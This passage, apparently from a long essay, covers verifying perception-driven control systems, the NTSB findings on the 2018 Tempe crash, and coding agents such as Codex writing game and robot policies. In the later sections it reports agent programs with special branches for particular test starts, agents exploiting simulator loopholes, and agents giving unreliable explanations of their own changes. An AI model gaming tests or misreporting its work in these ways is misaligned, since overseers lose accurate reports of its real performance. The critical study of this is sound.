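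Engineers can choose a larger margin, but the car will then brake when it doesn't need to. If the distance estimate can be wrong by 20 metres in either direction, as it might be in fog, the threshold has to rise to 55.3 metres. The car will then brake fully for an obstacle 75 metres away whenever perception underestimates the distance by 20 metres.

No margin helps if perception misses the obstacle, so the limit on the error needs a second clause, such as "perception reports every obstacle within 60 metres". The limit on distance error is easy to test because distances can be measured, but testing the second clause requires a definition of "obstacle". The same requirement made it hard to write a specification for an end-to-end network.

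### Perception contracts

A perception contract states a limit on the perception error and the conditions in which that limit should hold. The magazine Nautilus compares it to knowing that a speedometer is never off by more than 5 miles per hour. A driver who keeps the reading at least 5 miles per hour below the speed limit will never speed.

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, developed a way to construct these limits from data. One of their test systems is a small electric car that follows a lane 4 metres wide at 2.8 metres per second in a simulator. LaneNet, a widely used neural network, finds the lane markings in each camera picture. Other software turns these into two numbers, the distance d from the middle of the lane and the angle ψ between the car and the lane. The decision logic is a standard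 steering formula:

> steering angle = ψ + arctan(0.45 × d/2.8), limited to between −0.61 and 0.61 radians

The researchers divided the car's possible positions and headings into as many as 160 cells and built a contract for each cell in two steps:

1. They ran the perception system on pictures from the cell and fitted a linear formula that predicts its typical reading from the true values. This captures any regular bias, such as placing the car too far to the left.
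2. They searched for the reading closest to the typical one that would make the program steer wrongly. The contract allows every reading closer than that.

"Wrongly" means that the car's combined error in position and angle would grow from one time step to the next. Only the first step of the method uses data about perception. The second uses the controller and the car's motion, so it determines how much error the system can tolerate, not how much perception makes. In the braking example, perception might typically overestimate by 1 metre. The program can tolerate an overestimate of 3 metres, so the contract would allow readings up to 2 metres above the typical one.

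The loop is then safe for every reading the contract allows. Hsieh and colleagues confirmed this by running CBMC, a tool that checks C programs, on the steering code together with the model of the car's motion.

The researchers still had to find out how often actual readings satisfy the contract, and they could do this only by sampling. They collected at least 300 simulated pictures for each cell, covering three types of road and two lighting conditions. With the finest division into cells, more than 90 percent of the readings satisfied the contract in several cells, but almost none did near the middle of the lane. A car that is already well placed will drift slightly after almost any misreading, and the requirement allows no drift. This slight drift is harmless, and the problem disappeared when they required only that the combined error stay below a fixed limit.

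But the readings also often broke the contract when the car was far to one side and pointing further outwards, and the looser requirement did not help there. The contract was therefore least reliable in some of the states where it mattered most.

Even in the good cells, 300 pictures only let the researchers say with 90 percent confidence that the true rate is no more than 6.2 percentage points below the measured one, so a measured rate of 95 percent would guarantee only about 89 percent at that confidence. Since the program decides ten times a second, even a true rate of 95 percent would mean one reading outside the contract every two seconds on average. Most of these readings would not cause an accident, because the next reading can correct the steering, but the proof doesn't cover what happens after any of them.

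Hsieh and colleagues warn against treating the rate as the probability that the car is safe, because they sampled positions and conditions evenly, regardless of how often each occurs on a road. The rates rose when they tested only two-lane roads, so a contract for a narrow set of conditions is easier to satisfy. They found a similar pattern for a robot that drives between rows of crops.

### Acting on the most dangerous possibility

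*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) separates two conditions that a perception contract must meet. Correctness means the machine stays safe for every reading the contract allows, and a tool can prove correctness. Conformance means perception's readings stay within the contract. For a complex perception system, engineers can only estimate conformance from data.

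Their experiments show how much can go wrong when the decision logic is sound but perception isn't. A simulated car had to stay in its lane behind another vehicle in 54 scenarios, which combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. The controllers used RSS, Mobileye's formula for a safe distance, to decide when to brake hard. The car was safe in every scenario when they received the true distances and angles. When they received estimates from LaneNet and YOLO, networks that detect lanes and objects, the car left its lane or hit the vehicle ahead in all 45 bad-weather scenarios. The researchers had deliberately made the bad weather extreme.

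They then added a correction between perception and the controller. For each reading, another network predicts a set of situations that could have produced it, and the controller acts on the most dangerous one. If perception reports 38 metres but the true distance could be between 31 and 42, the controller acts as if it were 31. This margin grows when perception is less certain, unlike a fixed margin of 3 metres.

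The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe. In those 33, the car took only 2.8 percent longer on average than with perfect perception, so it was not just braking all the time. In the other 12, the true situation fell outside the predicted set at some point, so conformance failed. On test data from scenarios not used in training, the set contained the true situation 91.2 percent of the time.

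Nine of the 12 failures involved the same steering method, and the simplest of the three methods had none. Some decision logic evidently works better than others when readings break the contract, a difference that a proof can't show if it assumes the contract always holds.

In *VISION-SLS*, Leeman, Zhan and colleagues (2026) instead plan the machine's movements so that perception stays accurate. They measure how the perception error varies with the machine's state and fit a limit to that error. Then they compute a path, and corrections to it, that avoid every obstacle as long as the errors stay within the limit. In one simulated task, an overhead camera guides a car through a car park, and a nearly opaque patch covers the middle of the image. The planned path goes round the hidden area, while a controller that treats its estimates as correct drives through it.

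The car broke a constraint, for example by touching an obstacle, in 1.6 percent of 750 runs, compared with 6.5 percent for the controller that treats its estimates as correct. A simulated quadrotor drone broke none. The guarantee rules out violations when all its assumptions hold, so at least one assumption must have failed in each of the roughly 12 runs where the car broke a constraint.

One obvious way the proof could fail in practice is that perception's error exceeds the limit set for it. When Leeman and colleagues fitted that limit to 50 measurements, it covered the error in 91.4 percent of 500 test states. With either 500 or 1,500 measurements, it covered 99 percent. They say the limit is most reliable near the conditions in which they took the measurements, and that a new environment requires new ones. They also tested the method on a small wheeled robot in an office, which completed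 all three runs safely. Three successes are encouraging, but at 95 percent confidence the failure rate could still be as high as 63 percent.

### Worst-case and statistical limits

A worst-case limit on perception's error would remove the doubt about conformance, and researchers can now prove such limits for small sets of pictures. Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, verified a network with about 657,000 parameters that locates 23 points on a parked aircraft. Other software uses those points to calculate the aircraft's position relative to the camera. Luo and Liu pasted people and vehicles into a photograph to create up to four altered copies, then tried to prove that the network locates the points accurately enough in every blend of the original and the copies.

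The loosest setting allowed position errors of up to 4 metres in two directions and 20 metres in the third. If the added objects did not overlap the aircraft, the proof succeeded for 97 to 99.5 percent of the photographs. With a tenth of that tolerance, it succeeded for only 5 to 10 percent, although random testing found no failure in about 90 percent. With four objects overlapping the aircraft, the proof succeeded for 52 percent at the loosest setting and 2 percent at the strictest.

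Each of these proofs covers one photograph and its blends, so it doesn't establish a limit for all pictures of parked aircraft. Proofs that use image generators cover a wider range of pictures, but only those the generator can produce.

Most researchers therefore settle for a statistical limit. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) obtains one with conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set a limit for the next case. Suppose engineers record 99 drives and note the largest error in distance during each. If the 95th smallest of these values is 3 metres, the error on a new drive has at least a 95 percent chance of staying within 3 metres throughout, provided the drive comes from the same mix of conditions as the recorded ones. A closed-loop verifier can then treat 3 metres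 as the worst case. If it proves that the car never hits anything, the conclusion holds with at least 95 percent probability.

A statistical guarantee is much weaker than a worst-case proof, even though the verifier does the same work. It covers only a share of all drives, rather than every permitted starting situation, so the failures can all occur in one kind of situation. If 2 percent of drives begin facing a low sun and every one of them ends in a crash, the 95 percent guarantee can still be true. The guarantee also no longer applies if conditions change, for instance if engineers record all the drives in summer and the car is still in use in November.

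High confidence also requires a lot of data. With N recorded drives, the method can't give a finite limit for a failure probability below 1/(N + 1). To claim that no more than one drive in a million will exceed the limit, engineers would have to record at least 999,999 drives. They would need nearly as much data as companies that rely on miles driven.

### Errors in successive frames

A single drive contains hundreds of pictures, so it is tempting to measure errors picture by picture and collect data much faster. Suppose the error stays within 3 metres in 95 percent of pictures, and a drive lasts ten seconds, or 100 decisions. The chance that a whole drive stays within the limit depends on how the errors are related:

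| How the errors occur | Drives that stay within the limit |
|---|---|
| Independently in each picture | 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6% |
| Throughout 5% of drives, for example those in fog | 95% |
| In five pictures of every drive, for example under a bridge | 0% |

95 percent per picture is compatible with all three. Real errors are rarely independent, because two pictures taken a tenth of a second apart show almost the same scene in almost the same light.

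Engineers can add up the chances of failure for each picture, which requires no assumption about how the errors are related. If each of the 100 pictures in a drive has at most a 0.05 percent chance of exceeding the limit, the chance that at least one does is at most 5 percent. But they need at least 1,999 recorded drives to get any limit this way, compared with 19 if they use the largest error in each drive. The limit is also usually wider, because it has to cover much rarer errors.

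Assuming that perception errors are independent can also make a system look far too safe. In the braking example, the car crashes only if perception overestimates the distance at two or three decisions in a row, while the obstacle is between 38.3 and 33.3 metres away. If each decision had an independent 1 percent chance of a large enough overestimate, the chance of a crash would be between one in 10,000 and one in a million. But if glare causes the error in the first picture, it will probably affect the next two, and the real chance could be close to one in 100.

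Geng, Waite and colleagues calibrate on whole drives but narrow the limit on perception error differently, by dividing the machine's possible states into regions and calculating a separate limit for each. This helps because the error often depends on the state; images blur at high speed, for example. The method keeps the total chance of failure at the chosen level. They tested it on Mountain Car with images and on a one-tenth-scale racing car with lidar. The ranges of states that the verifier had to cover were significantly smaller than with an earlier method whose limits vary with time.

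The recorded drives have to come from the same controller that is being verified. If the engineers change the braking threshold, the car will reach different positions and take different pictures, so the perception errors measured on the old drives may no longer be representative. A solver can repeat the proof about the code in seconds, but the engineers may have to record all the drives again to keep a guarantee about the whole car.

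### Quantities without a meaning

An engineer can check an estimated distance with a tape measure. If perception passes on a list of learned numbers that nobody has defined, the code may look readable without being so:

> if 0.8 × z₁ − 1.3 × z₂ > 0.4, then brake = 1

A reader can follow the arithmetic but can't tell when the car will brake. The line is in effect one more unit of the network, written as code. A solver can still prove that the program never brakes and accelerates together. But nobody knows whether the car should brake when z₁ is 0.9 and z₂ is 0.1, so an engineer has no sensible rule to prove about the estimate. Nobody can write a perception contract either, because z₁ has no true value to measure an error against.

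VISION-SLS is an intermediate case. It condenses the output of DINO, a general-purpose vision network, into a few learned numbers. Training also fits a formula that predicts these numbers from the machine's true state, such as its position, heading and speed. The limit on perception's error applies to the difference between the numbers and the formula's predictions. Engineers can therefore test what the numbers mean, although nobody chose their meaning in advance. Explaining why the car turned would still require translating the numbers back into quantities like position and speed, which is difficult if each number mixes several of them.

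Joint training can shift a quantity called "distance" by several metres, so a familiar name alone does not guarantee that the value is correct. Code keeps its advantages only if engineers can determine the true value of each quantity independently of the network and keep comparing it with the network's output.

### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from any crosswalk. The car's software classified objects, predicted their paths and planned the car's movements in separate stages, and it recorded the results. The US National Transportation Safety Board used this record to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the car was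 travelling at about 20 metres per second.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
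| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer round |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |

The sensors had detected the woman by 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away. It could have stopped in about 28 metres at its software's braking limit of 7 metres per second squared.

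The NTSB traced the failure to particular rules. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded the record of its earlier movement, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was crossing the road. It treated objects classified as "other" as stationary. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because the design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

Another rule applied when avoiding a collision would take braking that exceeded the limit or built up too abruptly. The software then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber added this rule because it worried about violent braking after false alarms. After that second, the software would brake as hard as allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. By then it couldn't, and the car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

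An end-to-end network would not have left a record like the one in Tempe unless it also produced readable outputs. Even that record doesn't show what in the sensor data made the classification keep changing.

Proofs about the code would probably not have saved the pedestrian. The software suppressed braking for one second, as its designers intended, so a solver would have confirmed that the rule worked as designed. A proof that the car would never hit a pedestrian would have needed a perception contract that covered people away from crosswalks, and the designers had not considered pedestrians there.

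Other protections also failed. The operator, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was streaming a television programme on a phone and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB also criticised Uber's inadequate safety culture. The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking could have acted as a separate safety checker, but it was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

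Uber could identify the faulty rules and change them one by one. The revised software keeps an object's movement history when its classification changes, and it brakes as hard as it is allowed to even when braking can only make a collision less severe. Uber said the new software would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact, when the car was still at least 75 metres away (Fortune, 2019).

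## Whether code can match a network and stay readable

Engineers can repair a code policy rule by rule, as those at Uber did, but this helps only if the policy performs well enough to use and stays readable. Hu and colleagues' programs scored about as well as networks in Car Racing and Lunar Lander, but both tasks are small, and harder ones tend to need longer programs.

### Games and walking robots

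In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng (2026) asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to write policies for games and simulated robots without training a neural network. A coding agent is a language model that can run programs and edit files, so Codex could repeatedly play a game, study a recording of what went wrong and change the code.

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. An early program returned the ball reliably but scored only 387, because the ball settled into a loop that hit no more bricks. Codex found the loop in a video and added a rule that shifts the point where the paddle meets the ball after a long time without points. The score rose to 507. A rule for fast, low balls brought it to 839. Finally, phasing out the shift as the ball approaches the paddle late in the game brought it to 864, the highest possible score. These versions read the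 positions of the ball and paddle from the game's memory. Codex later replaced that part with code that finds them by colour in the picture, and the program reached 864 again.

Ant is a simulated robot with four legs and eight joints that earns points for moving forwards and staying upright. Codex's first program moved the legs in a steady rhythm, left and right out of phase, and averaged 2,292 points. Adding a more elaborate rhythm and corrections for the robot's heading raised the average to 3,162. Codex then added model predictive control. At each step, the program tests dozens of small random changes to the gait in a simulator, picks the sequence of actions that works best and applies the first one. The final version averaged about 6,000 points, within the usual range for networks trained by reinforcement learning.

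The comparison favours the program because it can plan with an almost perfect model of its body and the ground while it walks. A trained network normally uses no such model when it acts, and a real robot would have to plan with a less accurate one.

To test the procedure beyond its showcase examples, Breakout and Ant, Weng also ran it without human help on 57 Atari games. Each game had three runs with pictures as input and three with the game's memory, 342 runs in all. On the usual scale, where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player, the median score after about 9.7 million steps was 0.81 with pictures and 0.59 with memory. Two versions of PPO reached 0.88 and 0.92 after 10 million steps. The programs were well ahead after the first million steps, but PPO stayed much stronger on some games, such as Atlantis and Road Runner. The step counts leave out the computing Codex needed to read logs,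 watch videos and write code.

In Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game in which points are rare, one run scored 400 with a script of 86 macro-actions (short fixed sequences of moves). The script plays them back almost regardless of what is on the screen. It is easy to read, but it would probably fail if the game started differently. Weng calls it a boundary case and expects such games to need programs that can search, remember and recover from mistakes.

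Weng also cannot imagine an agent solving ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs, with pure Python code. For robots, Weng therefore suggests using small networks for perception and code for the rules, safety limits and recovery. This is close to the hybrid Hu and colleagues proposed.

The programs in *Code to Control*, from September 2026, are shorter and do no planning. A small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote a program for each of six Atari games and revised it after every episode, for up to 20 episodes. The programs received a list of objects with their positions and speeds instead of images. They beat a PPO network trained for 100,000 steps on all six games. Against PPO trained for 20 million steps, they won on Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby and lost on Pong, Breakout and Freeway. Each score comes from the best single episode in a run, so it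 may overstate how well the program usually plays.

The programs took 11.4 microseconds to choose an action and the PPO network took 76.5. Atari games leave roughly 16,700 microseconds between frames, so the difference hardly matters there. The programs started from a finished list of objects, and finding objects in a real camera picture would take far longer. Planning is slower. A method that planned with a learned model of the game took 46 milliseconds per action, and one that called a language model for every action took 1.29 seconds.

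Code without planning did much worse at walking. For each simulated robot, a larger model, Claude Opus 4.8, proposed 14 quantities, and a search fitted the weights that turn them into motor commands. HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, scored 3,959 this way, compared with 11,837 for a planning program by Codex. Ant scored 1,004, but it earns points just for staying upright, so it may hardly have walked. Two other robots that earn such points, Hopper and Walker2d, moved 1.5 and 3.1 metres in 1,000 steps. The two studies may have used different versions of the tasks, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

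Short formulas did better at controlling fluids. *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem, 2026) compared programs written by coding agents with neural networks on 13 simulated tasks, such as blowing jets of fluid to reduce the drag on a cylinder. The agents had as many simulation steps as the networks had for training. Their programs beat the best network on eight tasks, matched it on two and lost on three. In a turbulent channel, a program cut drag by nearly 40 percent, compared with about 30 percent for the best network. On one cylinder task, the program scored slightly below the best network over the usual 80 steps. Over 400 steps, the program and a network trained with another algorithm stayed stable, but the PPO network did not.

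Garnier and colleagues also barred their agents from copying the simulator to look ahead. Codex's Ant program plans in a simulator, which would probably have broken that rule, so the fluid results are the fairer comparison between code and networks.

The 59-line Lunar Lander program in *Code Evolution for Control* is weaker evidence. It succeeded in 70 percent of episodes, compared with 60 percent for PPO, but its average reward was lower, at 144 compared with 214. The study scored its programs on ten episodes at a time. If the success rates also come from ten episodes, the program succeeded in only one more episode than PPO.

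### Robot arms

A robot arm in a kitchen has to find objects with a camera, so its program needs help from networks. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 language models could write Python programs for seven simulated tasks, such as lifting a cube, wiping up a spill and passing an object from one arm to the other. The models had to combine ready-made commands, including networks that pick out a named object in a picture and software that moves the arm to a given position.

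The models' success depended heavily on how much of the work people had already done. With high-level commands, a model mainly has to put the steps in the right order. The researchers then replaced these commands with their components, such as marking an object's pixels or calculating the joint angles that bring the hand to a point. According to The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks*, the models then had to write dozens of lines to do what one command had done.

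The average success rate fell with each reduction in help. With the least help, the best models succeeded in a little over 30 percent of trials. Seven of the researchers wrote programs from the same components and succeeded in 88.5 percent, but they could test and debug their programs first, while the models had one attempt.

Repeated attempts recovered much of the loss. After each program ran, the model received its printed output and error messages and could write another program, which started from wherever the robot had ended up. Adding camera pictures to this text made the results worse, but adding a separate vision model's written description of what had changed made them better. With these descriptions, Gemini 3 Pro did better with low-level components than it had in a single attempt with high-level commands. Hu and colleagues, however, found pictures slightly more useful than text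 in Lunar Lander, so the best kind of feedback probably depends on the task and the model.

Fu and colleagues then built CaP-Agent0, which combines these descriptions with nine candidate programs per turn and a library of nine functions taken from earlier successes. It matched or beat the human-written programs on four of the seven tasks. The comparison favors CaP-Agent0 because it could try again after a failure, while the human-written programs ran once, and because its library came from the same seven tasks. In a separate test, a wheeled robot had to find a radio and pick it up. CaP-Agent0 succeeded in 56 percent of 25 trials and a human-written program in 36 percent, mainly because CaP-Agent0 could reposition the robot when it was too close to see the radio.

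The researchers also compared CaP-Agent0 with π0.5, one of the vision-language-action models that replayed recorded movements in Grant and colleagues' experiments. In 30 tasks, they either swapped the positions of objects or changed the instruction to name a different object. The table gives success rates for three groups of tasks.

| Tasks that vary mainly in | π0.5, objects swapped | CaP-Agent0, objects swapped | π0.5, new instruction | CaP-Agent0, new instruction |
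|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 17% | 22% | 1% | 18% |
| Goal | 38% | 26% | 0% | 17% |
| Layout | 20% | 12% | 1% | 14% |

On average, π0.5 did slightly better with swapped objects, but it almost never followed a new instruction. This fits Grant and colleagues' finding that π0.5 usually carried out a task even when told not to. Two older vision-language-action models failed every time. CaP-Agent0 failed in about four out of five trials, so neither approach was close to reliable. The language models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better.

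Programs remain unreliable when the arm has to respond continuously to touch, as in pouring or inserting a peg. Fu and colleagues suggest leaving such movements to a learned model and using code for the order of steps and for recovery. A network would then control the arm when it is most likely to break something.

Nobody can read or verify CaP-Agent0's whole policy in advance, because its second program does not exist until the first has run. The policy also includes the language model that writes the next program. Engineers could check each program just before it runs, or build limits into the commands. One command for the real robot already accepts a maximum force.

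### What a reader can learn from the better programs

Some of the successful programs are still very short. In *Code to Control*, the core of the Pong program amounts to this:

> target = height of the ball + 5 × its vertical speed
>
> move the paddle towards the target unless it is within 4 pixels

An earlier version aimed at the ball's current height, so it arrived late and scored −8. This one scored +18, and a reader can see what changed and why it helped.

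The HalfCheetah controller from the same study is harder to follow. Each of its 14 terms has a clear meaning, such as forward speed or the difference between the front and back legs, but each of the six motor commands is a weighted sum of all 14. The controller is in effect a one-layer network with named inputs and 84 fitted weights.

Garnier and colleagues publish a more easily interpreted formula for steadying the waves in a film of liquid by blowing jets at it. For each jet, the program measures the flow upstream, combines its average, slope, curvature and last reading into one number, and waits 11 steps before acting on it. The delay makes sense because the wave takes time to reach the place where the controller has to flatten it. To adapt the program from five jets to ten, the agent kept this structure and changed a few constants, including the delay, which it shortened to 8 steps. The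 researchers warn against reading the constants as a physical model of the film.

The planning loop in Codex's Ant program is only about 20 lines long, and a programmer can follow each line but can't predict how the robot will move just by reading them. One intermediate version compared 48 sequences of eight steps, so it simulated 384 steps of physics for every real step. The sequences contain random numbers and build on the plan left over from the previous step, so a reader would have to run the same simulations to predict the next movement. Much of the program's performance comes from this planner, which is also the hardest part to predict. The score rose from 3,162 points to about 6,000 after Codex added it, although Codex also kept tuning the gait.

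The program does show what the planner optimizes for, because the formula that scores each simulated sequence is part of the code. An engineer can check, for example, whether it rewards forward speed or a particular body height. The CoinRun agents contained no such formula.

Readable code can also expose cheating. Early versions of Codex's programs for VizDoom, a first-person shooting game, used the game's map and contained special branches for particular random starts. Such branches raise the score on the test cases but are useless elsewhere. They are easy to recognise in code and remove, as happened here, whereas the same memorised behaviour could be hidden in a network's weights.

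The amount of code can itself become a problem. Besides the policy, Codex maintained detectors, tests, recordings, logs and notes on failed ideas, so the result resembled a software project. Weng warns that rules can pile up "until even the agent can no longer maintain the system". Length is only a rough guide to this risk. According to Weng, 500 lines in well-separated modules may be easy to maintain, while 80 lines that all affect one another may not be.

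A program need not keep growing if someone insists on simplifying it. In the Atari runs, Codex had to simplify the program after each new best score and confirm that the score had not fallen. In *Code Evolution for Control*, a longer search improved the Lunar Lander program and shortened it from 80 lines to 59.

### Measuring readability

Most of the evidence on which controllers people can follow comes from decision trees. An interpretable continuous control tree (ICCT) applies a series of yes-or-no tests, each on one input, then computes the action with a small formula. In *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Continuous Control*, Paleja, Niu and colleagues trained such trees directly by reinforcement learning, without a network to imitate. The table gives some of their results for Lunar Lander, where a score above 200 counts as success.

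| Policy | Adjustable numbers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, one input per formula | 69 | 190 |
| Tree, two inputs per formula | 101 | 258 |
| Tree, all eight inputs in every formula | 165 | 301 |
| Small network | 110 | 232 |
| Medium network | 222 | 289 |
| Large network | 68,610 | 299 |

The simplest tree falls just short of the threshold for a good score, so reaching it means giving up some readability. The best tree matches the large network's score with about 1/400 as many numbers, but this exaggerates the tree's advantage because the large network was much bigger than the task required. The medium network scores nearly as well with only 222 numbers.

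*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) tested whether people can follow these trees. Participants saw driving policies presented as a tree, a paragraph of text and a neural network. For each policy, they worked out how much the car would accelerate and whether it would change lanes in three situations. They were significantly more accurate with the tree than with the network. They were also quicker with the tree and the paragraph than with the network, and rated both as easier to interpret.

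Participants did worse in later trials, possibly because they were tired. An engineer reviewing a real driving policy would have to work through far more than six outputs.

Programs may be harder to use than decision trees. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees*, a study with 231 participants, both formats helped people predict actions on average, but participants rated the program hardest to use.

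Kohler and colleagues wanted a cheaper way than user studies to measure how readable a policy is. They trained about 40,000 small policies to imitate networks, then rewrote each one as plain Python with every operation spelled out. They measured the computing time per action as a stand-in for the effort of tracing one action, and the file size as a stand-in for the effort of reading the whole policy. Without the rewriting step, small and large policies of the same type had almost the same values, because the software hid the individual operations.

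A rough count shows why the two measures can give different results. Suppose one policy for Lunar Lander, which has eight inputs and four possible actions, is a balanced tree with 127 questions, and another is a network with two hidden layers of four units each.

| | Tree | Small network |
|---|---|---|
| To trace one action | 7 comparisons | 64 multiplications, plus additions |
| To read the whole policy | 127 questions and 128 actions | 12 formulas |

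The tree makes it easier to find out why the craft fired an engine at a particular moment, but the network is shorter to read in full. Kohler and colleagues take this point from a 2018 article by Zachary Lipton.

In their experiments, trees took the least computing time, but networks could have smaller files than trees with a similar number of parameters. No type of policy was best on every task. The best balance of score and readability came from a small network in Lunar Lander and from a tree in Pong. None of the small policies could solve Seaquest, an Atari game that needs 180 numbers to describe the scene. The number of inputs was by far the best predictor of how long a good policy took to compute an action.

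The two measures agree with earlier user studies about which formats are easier, but they were not designed for planners. Codex's Ant program uses a loop that is short and fairly clear, but writing the program out without loops would produce an enormous file containing hundreds of copies of a physics simulation.

### From one line to the whole flight

Working out a single action, as participants did in these user studies, is more demanding than reading a line, but a correct answer may still say little about what the machine will do. One branch of a Lunar Lander tree printed by Paleja and colleagues applies when the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 and the craft's angle is increasing:

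> main engine = 2.1 × angle + 0.2
>
> side engines = 9.8 × angle − 0.5

If the craft is tilted by 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), the answers are 0.41 and 0.48, and a participant who gave them would get full marks. But in the standard version of the game, the side engines don't fire for values between −0.5 and 0.5, so they would stay off. A reader who doesn't know this rule would wrongly expect a sideways push. Even a reader who knows it can't tell from one branch whether the craft will land, because that depends on hundreds of later decisions.

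The Flappy Bird program in *Code to Control* has a similar mismatch between its text and its behaviour. The player flaps to steer a bird through gaps between pipes. In three places, the program checks whether the bird is falling faster than a set limit and, if so, does not flap. Each time, the next line gives the same result regardless of speed, so removing all three checks would not change any action. A reader who assumed the checks had an effect would think that falling speed matters much more than it does.

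The program kept the bird alive for the full 20,000 steps of the test. The researchers then changed the game's physics in eight ways without changing the program. It still kept the bird alive under stronger gravity, added drag and a narrower gap, as did the programs from two other runs. Gravity does not appear in the code, so nobody could have predicted this by reading it. The researchers had to run the program, as they would with a network. In three of the five cases where a program failed, they restored full survival by adjusting only its constants.

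### When an AI reads the code for people

Weng argues that long programs used to be impractical only because people had to maintain them. A person who added a rule for one case often broke another, and eventually nobody dared to delete anything. A coding agent can search a large program, rerun all the old tests after each change and look up why an earlier idea failed. It could presumably also explain the program to an engineer who has no time to read it.

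Saving tests is a good way to handle maintenance. When Codex solves a situation, it can save that situation as a test, and any later change that breaks the solution will fail the test. But these tests cover only the saved situations. For example, the steel mill controller passed all its tests and still took less off a thicker slab than off a thinner one.

Codex wrote the reports on its own experiments. Weng reran several of the best programs and confirmed their scores, but the reruns can't show whether Codex was right about why each change helped, so its explanations are harder to rely on than the scores.

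Language models are also often wrong about the effects of their changes. In the Atari runs of *Code to Control*, 72 percent of the episodes scored below the best one so far, even though the model had a record of the previous game before each revision. The method succeeded because the researchers ran every version and kept the best. They could identify the best version by its game score, but there is no comparable score for an explanation.

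The agent that explains the code may also be working toward a high score. Garnier and colleagues warn that without strict limits, an agent may exploit loopholes in the simulator. They threw out any program that used hidden information or changed the task. If the agent had judged its own programs, it might have accepted a loophole as a clever solution. A different model could review the code, but models with similar training may make similar mistakes.

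People can reduce their dependence on the AI by asking it for statements they can check. If it reports that a car "brakes harder in sharp bends at higher speeds", an engineer can run the program at several speeds and compare the results. For a short program without loops, a solver can check the statement for every input. The engineer then depends on the solver, the translation into formulas and the wording of the statement, but no longer on the AI. A statement such as "the Ant robot never falls over" is harder to check, because a proof would have to cover the planner's simulations as well as the robot's real movements.

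An AI can help with a network similarly by running it on thousands of inputs and describing what it does. If people no longer read the policy themselves, code loses part of its advantage, but tools can still test its parts separately and change one rule without retraining the rest. The people responsible for the machine would still have to read the specifications and decide whether the tests cover enough, and both can also become too long to read carefully.
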